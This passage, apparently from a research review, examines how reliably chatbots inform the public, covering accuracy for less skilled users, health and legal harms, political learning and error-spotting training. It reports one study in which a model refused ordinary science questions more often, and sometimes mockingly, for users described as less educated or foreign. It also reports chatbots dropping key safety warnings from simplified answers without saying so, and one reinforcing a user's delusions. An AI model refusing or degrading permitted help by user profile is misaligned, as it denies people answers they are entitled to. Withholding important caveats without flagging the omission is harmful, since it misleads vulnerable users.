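The result for training concerns how often people look things up, so it doesn't show that training fails to help them ask better questions or judge the replies. The analysis also covers only people who had already adopted a chatbot. People over 65 who have done so may be unusually curious or confident for their age. Fewer older people use chatbots at all, so the age group as a whole probably still asks them fewer questions.

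Savoldi and colleagues worry most about older users, who rated their own ability to recognise errors lowest and stood out for using chatbots to seek medical advice and check facts. The concern is reasonable, but the team did not test whether participants would notice a wrong answer or measure whether anyone came to harm.

This is the survey mentioned earlier in which 39% of chatbot users said chatbots had partly or completely replaced their web searches. They make up about 31% of the whole sample. The paper's abstract describes generative AI as supplanting other technologies to become "a primary information source", but its discussion says only that the findings hint at this potential. The cautious wording fits the data better, because most users did not report any replacement and most of those who did said it was only partial. Some respondents may also have been thinking of Google's AI summaries,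 which the team could not rule out.

People who had replaced an older tool of any kind chose convenience (38%) and flexibility (30%) as reasons more often than accuracy (19%) or reliability (8%). An easy-to-use tool may appeal especially to people who find searching difficult, whether or not they think its answers are better.

### Whether less skilled people get worse answers

A chatbot may answer the same question differently for two people if it has information about who they are. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this at MIT with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3. They put a short description of the user before each of 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. One description introduced Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get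 much schoolin'". Another, written in broken English, introduced Alexei, from a Russian village.

In one part of the study, the team wrote pairs of descriptions that differed only in education. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Description of the user | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
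| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

The user's education made no significant difference to GPT-4's answers. Claude's score fell by two or three percentage points when the user was described as a less educated American, but by more than 25 for a less educated Iranian. Llama did worse with every description. Among the Americans, it did worst with the more educated one, so the extra text itself may have lowered its score.

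GPT-4 did lose accuracy in other parts of the study. With a different set of less educated users, its science score fell from 96% to between 93% and 94%. In the main experiment, all three models did significantly worse on the questions about misconceptions when the user was less educated or not a native English speaker.

Claude's score fell partly because it refused more questions, and the team counted only correct answers. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when given no description of the user and 3.0% for less educated Americans. For example, when the user was described as a less educated Russian, Claude declined to say which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than ordinary bombs do, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. With no description, it correctly answered that nuclear bombs do. The team also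 found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users.

In the main experiment, GPT-4's accuracy did not drop significantly on the science questions, so MIT News (2026) slightly overstated the results when it reported significant drops for all three models on both sets of questions. The date of the coverage can also mislead readers, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026 but the models are from 2024.

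The team acknowledges that the descriptions are caricatures, and few people describe themselves before asking about science. But many chatbots now save notes about their users, so if someone mentions once that they left school early, the chatbot could use that in later conversations.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested such notes on five newer, inexpensive models. For each of 100 everyday situations, the test listed two or three things the person needed to know, and two AI judges checked whether the answer included them. For example, someone who asks where to keep a petrol generator out of the rain needs a warning about carbon monoxide.

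A note saying that the user had left school at 15 made no significant difference in any of the five models. In one model, a note saying that English was the user's second language raised the share of answers that left out something important by 8 percentage points. A preference for short, simple answers had a much larger effect, whether it was in the saved notes or in the question.

| Share of answers missing something important | No preference | Note: prefers short, simple answers | Question adds "Please keep it simple" |
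|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 51% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 13% |

When the preference was in the notes, between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The exact rates may be off, because AI models wrote and checked the situations and no subject expert reviewed them, but the direction of the result was the same for every model.

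People who struggle with reading have the most reason to ask for a simple answer, so they may lose the most information this way. Gemini's typical answer shrank from 482 words to 38 when the preference was in its notes. But the full answer may not serve them better, because someone who gives up after two paragraphs may never reach a warning further down. A short answer can also keep the important part. One 23-word reply from the same Gemini model still included the instruction to put the generator at least 20 feet from the house.

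Cahyono also had an AI model play the user and state what it would do after reading each answer. Its plans were hardly worse when an answer left out information, because it could fill the gaps from its own knowledge. A person who knows little about the subject may not be able to do that. If the man who takes warfarin asks for a simple answer and the chatbot tells him only to avoid ibuprofen, he might take aspirin instead, which also raises the risk of bleeding.

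The wording of a question seems to affect the quality of the answer much less than the choice of chatbot does. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 low-risk health questions, in versions worded to suggest high or low health literacy. The low-literacy wording made answers about 0.12 points worse on a five-point scale of how much useful information they left out, while the gap between the best and worst models was about 0.79 points. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

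Fluency in English may matter more when people want help with writing. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on more than 190,000 versions of real requests. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests, though not their spelling mistakes, and gave substantially worse responses to the least fluent ones.

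None of these newer studies repeats the MIT accuracy test, so they can't show that the gap has closed. But they suggest that people with weak skills are now more likely to get an incomplete answer than a false one, at least on everyday and health questions.

### How researchers measure literacy

Studies of literacy often seem to disagree because they measure different things. Some researchers ask people to rate their own skills, as Savoldi and colleagues did. Others test people's knowledge, for example by asking whether a statement about AI is true. Others give people a task, such as finding the more credible of two web pages, and record how well they do.

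The same person can score very differently on self-rated digital skills, knowledge of language models, and the ability to spot a wrong answer. A retired pharmacist who avoids computers would probably rate her digital skills as poor and fail a quiz about language models, yet she would notice at once if a chatbot gave a dangerous answer about warfarin. A student who uses ChatGPT every day might rate himself highly and pass the quiz, but accept the same answer.

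Self-ratings are much higher among people who use chatbots, which is unsurprising because these ratings reflect confidence and experience as well as skill. Knowledge tests can give the opposite result, as the true-or-false test in the 2026 Reuters survey did. Studies of trust also conflict. Savoldi and colleagues cite one in which people with more training and literacy trusted AI more, and another in which a deeper understanding of how AI works reduced trust.

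Tully and colleagues concluded in a 2025 paper that people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to AI. According to Savoldi and colleagues, Tully's team found that these people see AI as "magical". If so, the people who know least about chatbots' errors might be the keenest to use them.

The evidence from actual use is weaker. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the study from that paper in which people reported how often they had used five types of AI tool. People with lower literacy used AI more overall, but after adjusting for demographics, literacy did not significantly predict the use of text tools, the type most relevant to looking things up. The overall link came from non-text tools, which fewer people use. These results don't rule out a modest link for chatbots or show whether less knowledgeable people trust the answers more.

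People with higher AI literacy may also be more overconfident. In a 2025 study by Fernandes and colleagues, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They overestimated their scores by about four points on average, and those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. Participants rated their own AI literacy, so those with high ratings may have been people who are confident about everything. Judging one's own performance is also different from spotting an error in a chatbot's answer.

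### Whether less skilled people miss more errors

In the Italian survey, users over 65 rated their ability to recognise errors at −0.10, just below neutral, while users under 55 rated theirs at about 0.55. These ratings are weak evidence of a difference in ability, because people who miss an error usually don't find out. About 40% of users said they had come across errors or bias in a chatbot's output, and another 24% weren't sure.

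Some experimental evidence suggests that literacy helps. People who knew more chatbot terms did better in the Yazan experiment when the chatbot was wrong, and Aslett and colleagues linked lower digital literacy to less reliable search results. But most participants in the Yazan experiment were graduates, so its result may not hold for adults who struggle to read a page of text.

Low digital literacy may also affect how well people judge answers less than one would expect. Readers in a study by Steyvers and colleagues did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones by reading them, so people with weaker skills could not have done much worse. Knowing the subject probably matters more for this task than being good with computers.

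Digital literacy is more likely to matter once someone doubts an answer. A skilled user can look for the health service's page, check its date and decide which source to believe if two disagree. Most adults in the OECD's tests scored below the level this requires. Someone who can't do this may have to accept the answer, ignore it or ask another person. But a person with weak digital skills who asks a good pharmacist may be safer than a skilled user who relies on the web.

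### How chatbots can help less skilled people

For people with weak digital skills, it is fair to compare a chatbot with what they would have managed without one. They may have got little from a list of links or a long article. A chatbot can explain a word, shorten a paragraph or answer a follow-up question without making them start again. Even if its answers are sometimes wrong, they may end up better informed than they would have been without it.

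*More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of how patients used language models while seeking care, reports that one patient learned the steps of a throat examination and others asked how to take their prescribed medicines. Another asked gynaecological questions without the discomfort of feeling judged by a doctor. These accounts show why people find chatbots helpful, but not whether the answers were right.

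Evidence that AI helps less literate people understand more is harder to find. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes a tool that retrieves medical information and explains diabetes in plain language. In 45 of 49 responses, people said they were willing to use it again, but this doesn't measure how well they understood the explanations. *ReLay* (2026) studied plain-language summaries written by AI, but its participants generally had adequate health literacy and more than a third used AI every day, so its results may not apply to people who need help to read a leaflet.

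Plainer answers can also be less accurate or leave out facts. In *RephQA* (2025), researchers trained models to give more readable answers to health questions, and accuracy often fell. One simplified answer about cholesterol medicines named statins but merged the other types into a single vague sentence. Cahyono found the same problem when users asked for simplicity.

Speaking to a chatbot could help people who find typing or spelling difficult. In the Italian survey, however, only 2% of users mainly spoke to chatbots and 85% mainly wrote. Many said that writing gave them more control, and some found speaking to a device awkward or worried about transcription errors. The users surveyed were mostly graduates, so adults who struggle to write might well choose differently. Even so, two people who said they were dyslexic preferred writing, so voice may not suit everyone with a reading difficulty.

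Chatbots could also help people whose language has little material online. In the Italian survey, 57% of graduates who used chatbots sometimes used English with them, compared with 38% of non-graduates. People who can use only one language depend more on how well a chatbot works in that language.

For some languages and subjects, the best models now work about as well as they do in English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on engineering questions in Persian and English. The models' scores in English ranged from slightly lower than in Persian to 2.5 percentage points higher, and the overall difference was not significant. Changing the language often changed individual answers, but about as many got better as got worse.

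Chatbots are less accurate about local facts in less widely written languages. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested six leading models and two smaller ones adapted for Nigeria on Nigerian statistics. The leading models were most accurate in English, then Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa and Igbo, and least accurate in Yorùbá, the same order as the amount of web text in each language. The adapted models did much worse in every language, so extra training in a language doesn't by itself supply the missing facts.

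A Yorùbá speaker who also reads English can get a more accurate answer by switching languages, but someone with little schooling is less likely to have that choice. A search engine may not help much either, because it relies on the same small number of pages. The Nigerian and Iranian studies tested models, not people, so they do not show how often a less accurate answer in someone's own language is still better than the information that person would otherwise have had.

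## What happens when errors go unnoticed

Some people have been harmed by acting on chatbot errors, including a man who poisoned himself with a salt substitute and litigants who gave courts invented precedents. These are individual cases, and there is no good estimate of how common such harm is. In several randomised comparisons, people who used chatbots ended up about as well informed as people who used search engines. But in a British health trial, most people who used chatbots could not name the right illness, even though the chatbots could when tested alone.

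### How many wrong answers people accept

The number of wrong answers a person ends up believing depends on how many questions they ask, how often the chatbot is wrong and how often they catch its mistakes:

accepted errors = questions × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that a person rejects, either because they sound odd or because the person checked them. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong and a woman catches 40% of its errors. She then believes six wrong answers in every 100. A newer version gets 4% wrong, but she has grown used to good answers and now catches 10% of errors, so she believes 3.6 wrong answers in every 100.

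The error rate fell by 60%, but the number of errors she accepts fell by only 40%. If she had stayed as alert as before, she would accept 2.4 errors. Lower vigilance can't cancel out an improvement this large, because even if she caught nothing she would accept four errors, fewer than before. It could cancel out a smaller one. If the error rate fell from 10% to 8% and the share of errors she caught fell from 40% to 20%, she would accept 6.4 errors, slightly more than before. Asking more questions can also cancel out the improvement. If she asked the better chatbot 200 questions, she would accept 7.2 errors, though she would also get 192 right answers.

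An error that someone believes does harm only if they act on it and the mistake matters. The harm also depends on what they would otherwise have done. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of political conversations with chatbots, people bring chatbots requests that they might otherwise have taken to search engines, government websites or human helpers, or not made at all. If 100 searches would have left the woman with five false beliefs, she ends up with 1.4 fewer by using the newer chatbot. If asking a pharmacist would have left her with only one, she ends up with 2.6 more. If she would have asked nobody, she gains 96 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones, which leaves her better off if the questions are about recipes but possibly worse off if they are about medicines.

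The formula leaves out correct answers that don't help because the person rejects them, misunderstands them or never asks the right question. In health, these cases may matter as much as errors that people accept.

### The Oxford health trial

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Each person read medical scenarios, such as one about a young man who develops a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. A control group used whatever source they normally would.

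| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition.

In their conversations with the chatbots, people often left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about. The chatbots usually mentioned a relevant condition, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and people often failed to pick out the right one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding on the brain, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

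So a better detection rate would have solved only part of the problem, since many people went wrong after the chatbot had given them the correct information. The trial also shows why chatbots shouldn't be judged by exam scores, because the models alone did about 60 percentage points better than people using them. Newer chatbots may narrow this gap if they ask for missing details. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that people value this, even when it delays the answer by several turns. The Oxford results may not apply exactly to patients, because nobody in the trial was ill, and someone with a real headache can describe it from experience.

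### Cases of harm and simulated emergencies

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known case of physical harm. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks there recovering from bromide poisoning.

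His doctors never saw the conversation. When they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, it offered bromide as a substitute for chloride without a specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer he got may have been correct for a purpose other than his. He had studied nutrition at college, which seems to have made him confident enough to experiment without teaching him enough to spot the danger.

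Psychiatrists have described a different kind of harm. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had triggered the episode, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. A person in this state is also quite different from someone looking up a fact.

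It is hard to tell from a few case reports how common such cases are. In a May 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, 29% of Americans said they used AI for health information at least monthly (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). OpenAI says over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a medical journal editorial. With that many users, some serious cases would occur even if the advice were very good. Many others probably go unrecorded, because a doctor has to ask what the patient read and then publish the case.

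Most of the more alarming figures come from tests with invented patients. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. It recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and more than needed in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026), which used synthetic patients and Japanese descriptions of illness, also found that a commercial model persistently underrated urgent symptoms.

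These tests identify dangerous answers, but a real person who received one might still call an ambulance or ask a relative. In a study by Zada and colleagues, expert and non-expert raters both judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT responses correct. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, similarly notes that the study did not measure misdiagnosis or delayed treatment.

Other harms are plausible but unmeasured. *Solidarity or Segregation?* warns that ChatGPT Health could falsely reassure people who can't easily see a doctor, but describes this as a risk that researchers have yet to establish. That may well happen, but the tool could also help these people more than it helps people with a family doctor, because they might otherwise get no advice at all. Existing safety reviews don't settle this. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary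 care* found only four eligible studies, all of older systems that follow fixed rules.

### Trials in which chatbots improved health decisions

People with medical training can make much more accurate diagnoses with a language model. In a randomised trial of 68 medical students, those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one (*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*). In a case involving a rare disease of the blood vessels, about 85% of the students with a model made the correct diagnosis, and none of the others did.

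People can benefit from a language model's help even when some of its answers are wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions made 736 paired decisions with help from a model, without knowing that some of its answers and citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the doctors became more accurate overall, but some of the errors misled them.

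The results probably differ from those of the Oxford trial because medical students can tell which details of a case to give the model and can recognise a likely diagnosis in a list of five. If that explanation is right, chatbots help people most when they already know something about the subject. However, the tasks also differed, and no one has tested both groups on the same scenarios.

The evidence that chatbots help the general public is weaker. In *Investigating the Readability and Quality of AI Systems to Trending Questions*, chatbots' answers to some questions about food poisoning scored higher for information quality than Google's results. The researchers rated the texts but did not test whether readers understood them or acted on them correctly. *Towards Better Health Conversations* mentions anecdotal reports of language models finding crucial information that a patient's existing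 care had missed. These reports deserve about as much weight as the bromide case, because both are evidence that something can happen but not of how often it does.

### Invented precedents in court

Chatbot errors that caused trouble are best documented in law, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases each side cites. When a case doesn't exist, the court often says so in a published decision.

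In 2023 Felicity Harber appealed to a British tax tribunal against a penalty of about £3,265. She had no lawyer, and gave the tribunal nine invented decisions that seemed to support her. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known they were invented and couldn't have been expected to know how to check. She lost the appeal. The judge thought invented cases were likely to matter less in an appeal like hers, where the law is well settled, but noted that they waste time and public money.

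In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court found that 22 of the 24 cases cited by Jonathan Karlen, who was representing himself, were fictitious. Karlen blamed an online consultant who he said had posed as a lawyer and used AI. The court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay the other side $10,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had passed 500 entries by late 2025, and a large share involve people without lawyers. Lawyers make the mistake too, so legal training doesn't prevent it. The harm in most of these cases is a fine, a rebuke or wasted time, and it is harder to find someone who lost a case they would otherwise have won.

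The database is also biased towards failures, because courts publish decisions about fake precedents but have no reason to record that a chatbot helped someone explain an unfair eviction clearly. Many people who represent themselves can't afford a lawyer, so without a chatbot they might have sent a muddled letter or made no claim at all. Nobody can tell from these decisions whether chatbots help or hurt such people overall.

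### Voting and money

In the test of voting questions before the 2026 midterms, 14% of answers were wrong or outdated. A wrong registration deadline could keep someone from voting, but no one has measured how many votes, if any, are lost this way. Many voters also hear about deadlines from election offices, campaigns and relatives, who might correct the mistake in time.

Evidence about money is similar. When Which? asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance (a British tax-free savings limit), ChatGPT and Copilot did not point out that the limit was £20,000. Someone who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules. This was a test, though, and no saver lost money.

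In November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. He recovered the money because the chatbot belonged to the company he was dealing with. A traveller who got the same wrong answer from a general chatbot would have had a much weaker claim against the airline.

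### Political knowledge after using a chatbot or a search engine

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) measured what people believed after using a chatbot, so its results reflect both the facts they learned and the errors they accepted. The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to research political issues with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine.

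The four issues were climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Each person researched two of them, and the other two served as a comparison. Before and after their research, people rated their agreement with 16 statements, eight true and eight false, on a seven-point scale.

In both groups, doing research raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones by about 0.1 to 0.2 points. The changes were small, but there was no sign that chatbots did worse. Chatbot users also finished sooner, in about 18 minutes compared with 20. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that chatbots left people better informed.

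The paper's title slightly overstates its statistical results. Research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26 on the scale of the team's model. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13, so the benefit of a chatbot could be anywhere from about a third smaller to about half larger than that of a search engine. The team had decided in advance to treat differences within 0.05 of zero as negligible. Showing that the two tools were equivalent would normally require the whole range to fit within those limits, which it does not. However, a large disadvantage for chatbots does look unlikely.

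In further trials with 1,711 people, the team told GPT-4o either to argue for one side or to support whatever the person already believed. Neither instruction changed people's beliefs in the statements more than the ordinary version did. However, the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes a much larger project, with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. It found that chatbots can sway political attitudes. A person's attitude to a policy may be easier to shift than their belief in a particular fact.

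The conditions also favoured the chatbots, because the issues were familiar and the models had years of coverage to learn from. A question about yesterday's announcement would have been harder. But the chatbots were older models, and most current ones can search the web. One of the paper's authors worked at Anthropic, which makes one of the chatbots tested.

### Whether people lose the skill of judging for themselves

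Even a chatbot that gives accurate answers could do harm over time if people stop practising a skill they will need when it is wrong or unavailable. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the MIT Media Lab with 67 people over four weeks.

In weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

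| | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with just before | up 21.3 points on average |
| New items after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | down 15.3 points |
| Start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | down 6.8 points (not significant) |

Rani and colleagues measured the 15-point fall by comparing judgements made at the end of the first session with those made at the end of the week 4 session. Conner-Simons's Media Lab article, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, wrongly describes it as a decline from before the study started. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help that day, is the better test of lasting skill. It fell by less than half as much, and the true change could be anything from a 15-point fall to a small rise.

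The study had no control group that did the same task without AI, so some of the decline could be due to boredom or tiredness, especially as the last part of the session had two more items in weeks 2 and 4 than in week 0. Each person's score at each stage came from about four new items, so a 15-point fall means roughly 0.6 fewer right answers per person. Of the 105 people who signed up, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks.

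Accuracy on real items barely changed, while accuracy on fake ones fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Participants had become more willing to accept items as real, perhaps because they had got used to a chatbot pointing out the fakes. But tired participants might do the same if calling an item real takes less thought.

The chatbot was also unusually reliable, because the team had first removed the six items it misjudged and then told it to persuade people of the right answer. The 21-point gain is therefore close to a best case, since an ordinary chatbot would sometimes argue for the wrong answer just as fluently.

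*Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier 80-person experiment by the same team. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot, then returned to 60% on new items without it. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence that being corrected by a chatbot doesn't teach people to spot fake news. The evidence that they get worse at it is much weaker.

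### What people learn from chatbots and from search

Experiments on ordinary learning give conflicting results. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total. In most of them, people learned about a practical topic, such as how to grow vegetables, from either a chatbot or Google's links, and then wrote advice to a friend. Melumad reports in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that chatbot users put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. Readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used found the chatbot users' advice less helpful.

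The result held even when both tools presented the same facts, and when Google's ordinary links were compared with its AI Overviews. It also held when a chatbot added web links to its summary, because people who had read the summary had little motivation to click them. Melumad's explanation is that people learn more when they have to find, compare and combine information themselves.

In *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), participants learned about nutrition outside the laboratory, using either ChatGPT or Google (without AI summaries) for at least ten minutes a day for eight days. Each group started with 40 people, but only 14 finished in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group. On the final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 out of 17 and the Google group 12.9. The paper reports a p-value of 0.069, which corresponds to a one-sided test. The more usual two-sided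 test would give about 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

In their diaries, Google users described checking something against another source in 19% of entries, compared with 3% for ChatGPT users. ChatGPT tended to give people a finished meal plan or shopping list when they had asked about the principles behind one. In the final test, 95% of the Google group could interpret a nutrition label, compared with 57% of the ChatGPT group. Several ChatGPT users had complained that they never saw a real label. The study had few participants and many questions, so this is only tentative evidence.

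Two other experiments found the opposite or no difference. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (*Search or Chat?*, 2026) asked 194 people to research a familiar debate, such as whether schools should require uniforms. Afterwards, chatbot users listed an average of 2.8 new arguments and search users 2.6, and the two groups reasoned about equally well. Chatbot users took longer, about eight minutes compared with five and a half. The study was large enough to detect a moderate difference but could have missed a small one.

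*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI improved learning. In the experiment, 210 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT and other AI tools, and half could use only traditional sources such as Google and Wikipedia. The AI group scored 6.3 percentage points higher on a test taken without any help, and the gain was still there a week later. However, students who had used AI also broke the rules more often during the tests, which might have inflated their scores.

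The studies measured different things, which may explain much of the conflict. Melumad and Yun judged the advice people wrote, where a lack of effort is soon noticeable. Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge after making everyone write an essay, so even students with ChatGPT had to work on the material. Most used it to explain difficult ideas or summarise the reading, and only 16% of those with access used it to draft answers. A person who asks a chatbot a single question does none of this work, though they may only have wanted the answer.

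Reviews of teaching studies are broadly positive but mostly cover students taking courses. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that associate language models with moderate to large gains in knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials of personalised learning aids and found a gain of about half a standard deviation. It rated this evidence as very low certainty because the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find a large benefit or a substantial loss.

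### Outcomes for people with weak digital skills

None of these trials reports its main result separately for people with low digital literacy, and their samples would make that difficult. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's study, 87% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The Luettgau, Rani and Mittal trials all recruited through Prolific, whose members are comfortable enough online to earn money there. Rani and colleagues asked participants about their AI literacy but did not break down their main results by it.

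The closest evidence is about prior knowledge. *Reimagining plant science training in the era of generative artificial intelligence* cites a study in which students who knew little about a topic learned less with language models than students who already knew a lot, which could widen existing gaps. Contractor and Reyes found the largest gains among students in the middle of the range and smaller gains at both ends. Neither result is about digital skill, and even students at the bottom of a university class are far more educated than many adults.

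The model of accepted errors at least shows why the effect of a chatbot on people with weaker skills also depends on what they would have used instead. Suppose a man never catches a mistake. With a chatbot that gets 4% of answers wrong, he ends up with four false beliefs per 100 questions, slightly more than the woman who catches a tenth of its errors. But if he finds search engines confusing and would have drawn the wrong conclusion from 12 of the same 100 searches, he has eight fewer false beliefs with the chatbot, while she has only 1.4 fewer. If he would have asked his daughter, who is a nurse, he is probably worse off with the chatbot.

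## What helps people catch errors

Remedies for chatbot errors should help people tell wrong answers from right ones, because people who doubt everything reject right answers too. In a Canadian experiment, a short video about AI may have made people doubt right and wrong answers alike. A two-hour workshop for French pupils did better, at least when researchers tested them two days later. Signals that mark the specific answers or passages where a model's confidence is low look more promising than general warnings, and they require less effort from the user. The EU now regulates ChatGPT as a very large search engine, but the extra duties don't apply until January 2027.

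### Warnings about AI

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested whether a video of about two minutes could help people recognise false news. In November 2023 they randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a video showing how ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator, can produce political disinformation, such as a fake story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another watched the same tools make art, including a poem about a car made of potatoes. The third saw no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items had happened. Four items were real and four were AI-generated fakes.

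People who had watched the disinformation video called more items false, with an odds ratio of 1.16, which would take someone from calling 52% of items false to about 56%. The team found no sign that the extra "false" answers were mainly about fake items. Average d′, which measures how well people tell real items from fake ones, was 0.14 in this group and 0.12 in the group that saw no video, so both groups were close to guessing.

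Even the extra doubt is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When the team calculated a response bias for each person, the three groups did not differ significantly. The significant result comes from a regression on more than 7,000 ratings. Each person gave eight ratings, but the regression seems to have treated every rating as independent, which makes an effect look more certain than it is.

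The video gave no advice on how to spot a fake, so the study tested the effect of warning people rather than teaching them. Most people who saw the disinformation video wrote that it had scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe. Judging a news picture is also different from judging a chatbot's answer. But the sample was more typical of the population than most in this field, with quotas for age, gender and education, and 64% of participants had never been to university.

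### Lessons in questioning an answer

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The workshop combined practice with an explanation of how language models fail. Pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary.

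Two days later, the pupils worked through six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the researchers didn't tell the pupils this. A control group did the same problems without attending the workshop.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested prompt when it was complete | 74% | 79% |
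| Used the suggested prompt when it was incomplete | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |

The first two rows correspond to a d′ of about 0.6 with the workshop and 0.4 without it. This difference was not statistically significant, so part of the workshop's effect may have been to make pupils warier of all the suggested prompts. The increase in follow-up questions is clearer, and it is useful because pupils asked them after prompts that tended to get poor answers.

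Pupils also judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Both groups judged more accurately after a complete prompt than after an incomplete one, and the difference was larger in the workshop group. Clerc and colleagues interpret this larger difference as better judgement. They may be right, but the analysis covers only the suggested prompts that pupils chose to use. The workshop group had rejected more of the incomplete prompts, so the two groups judged different selections of answers.

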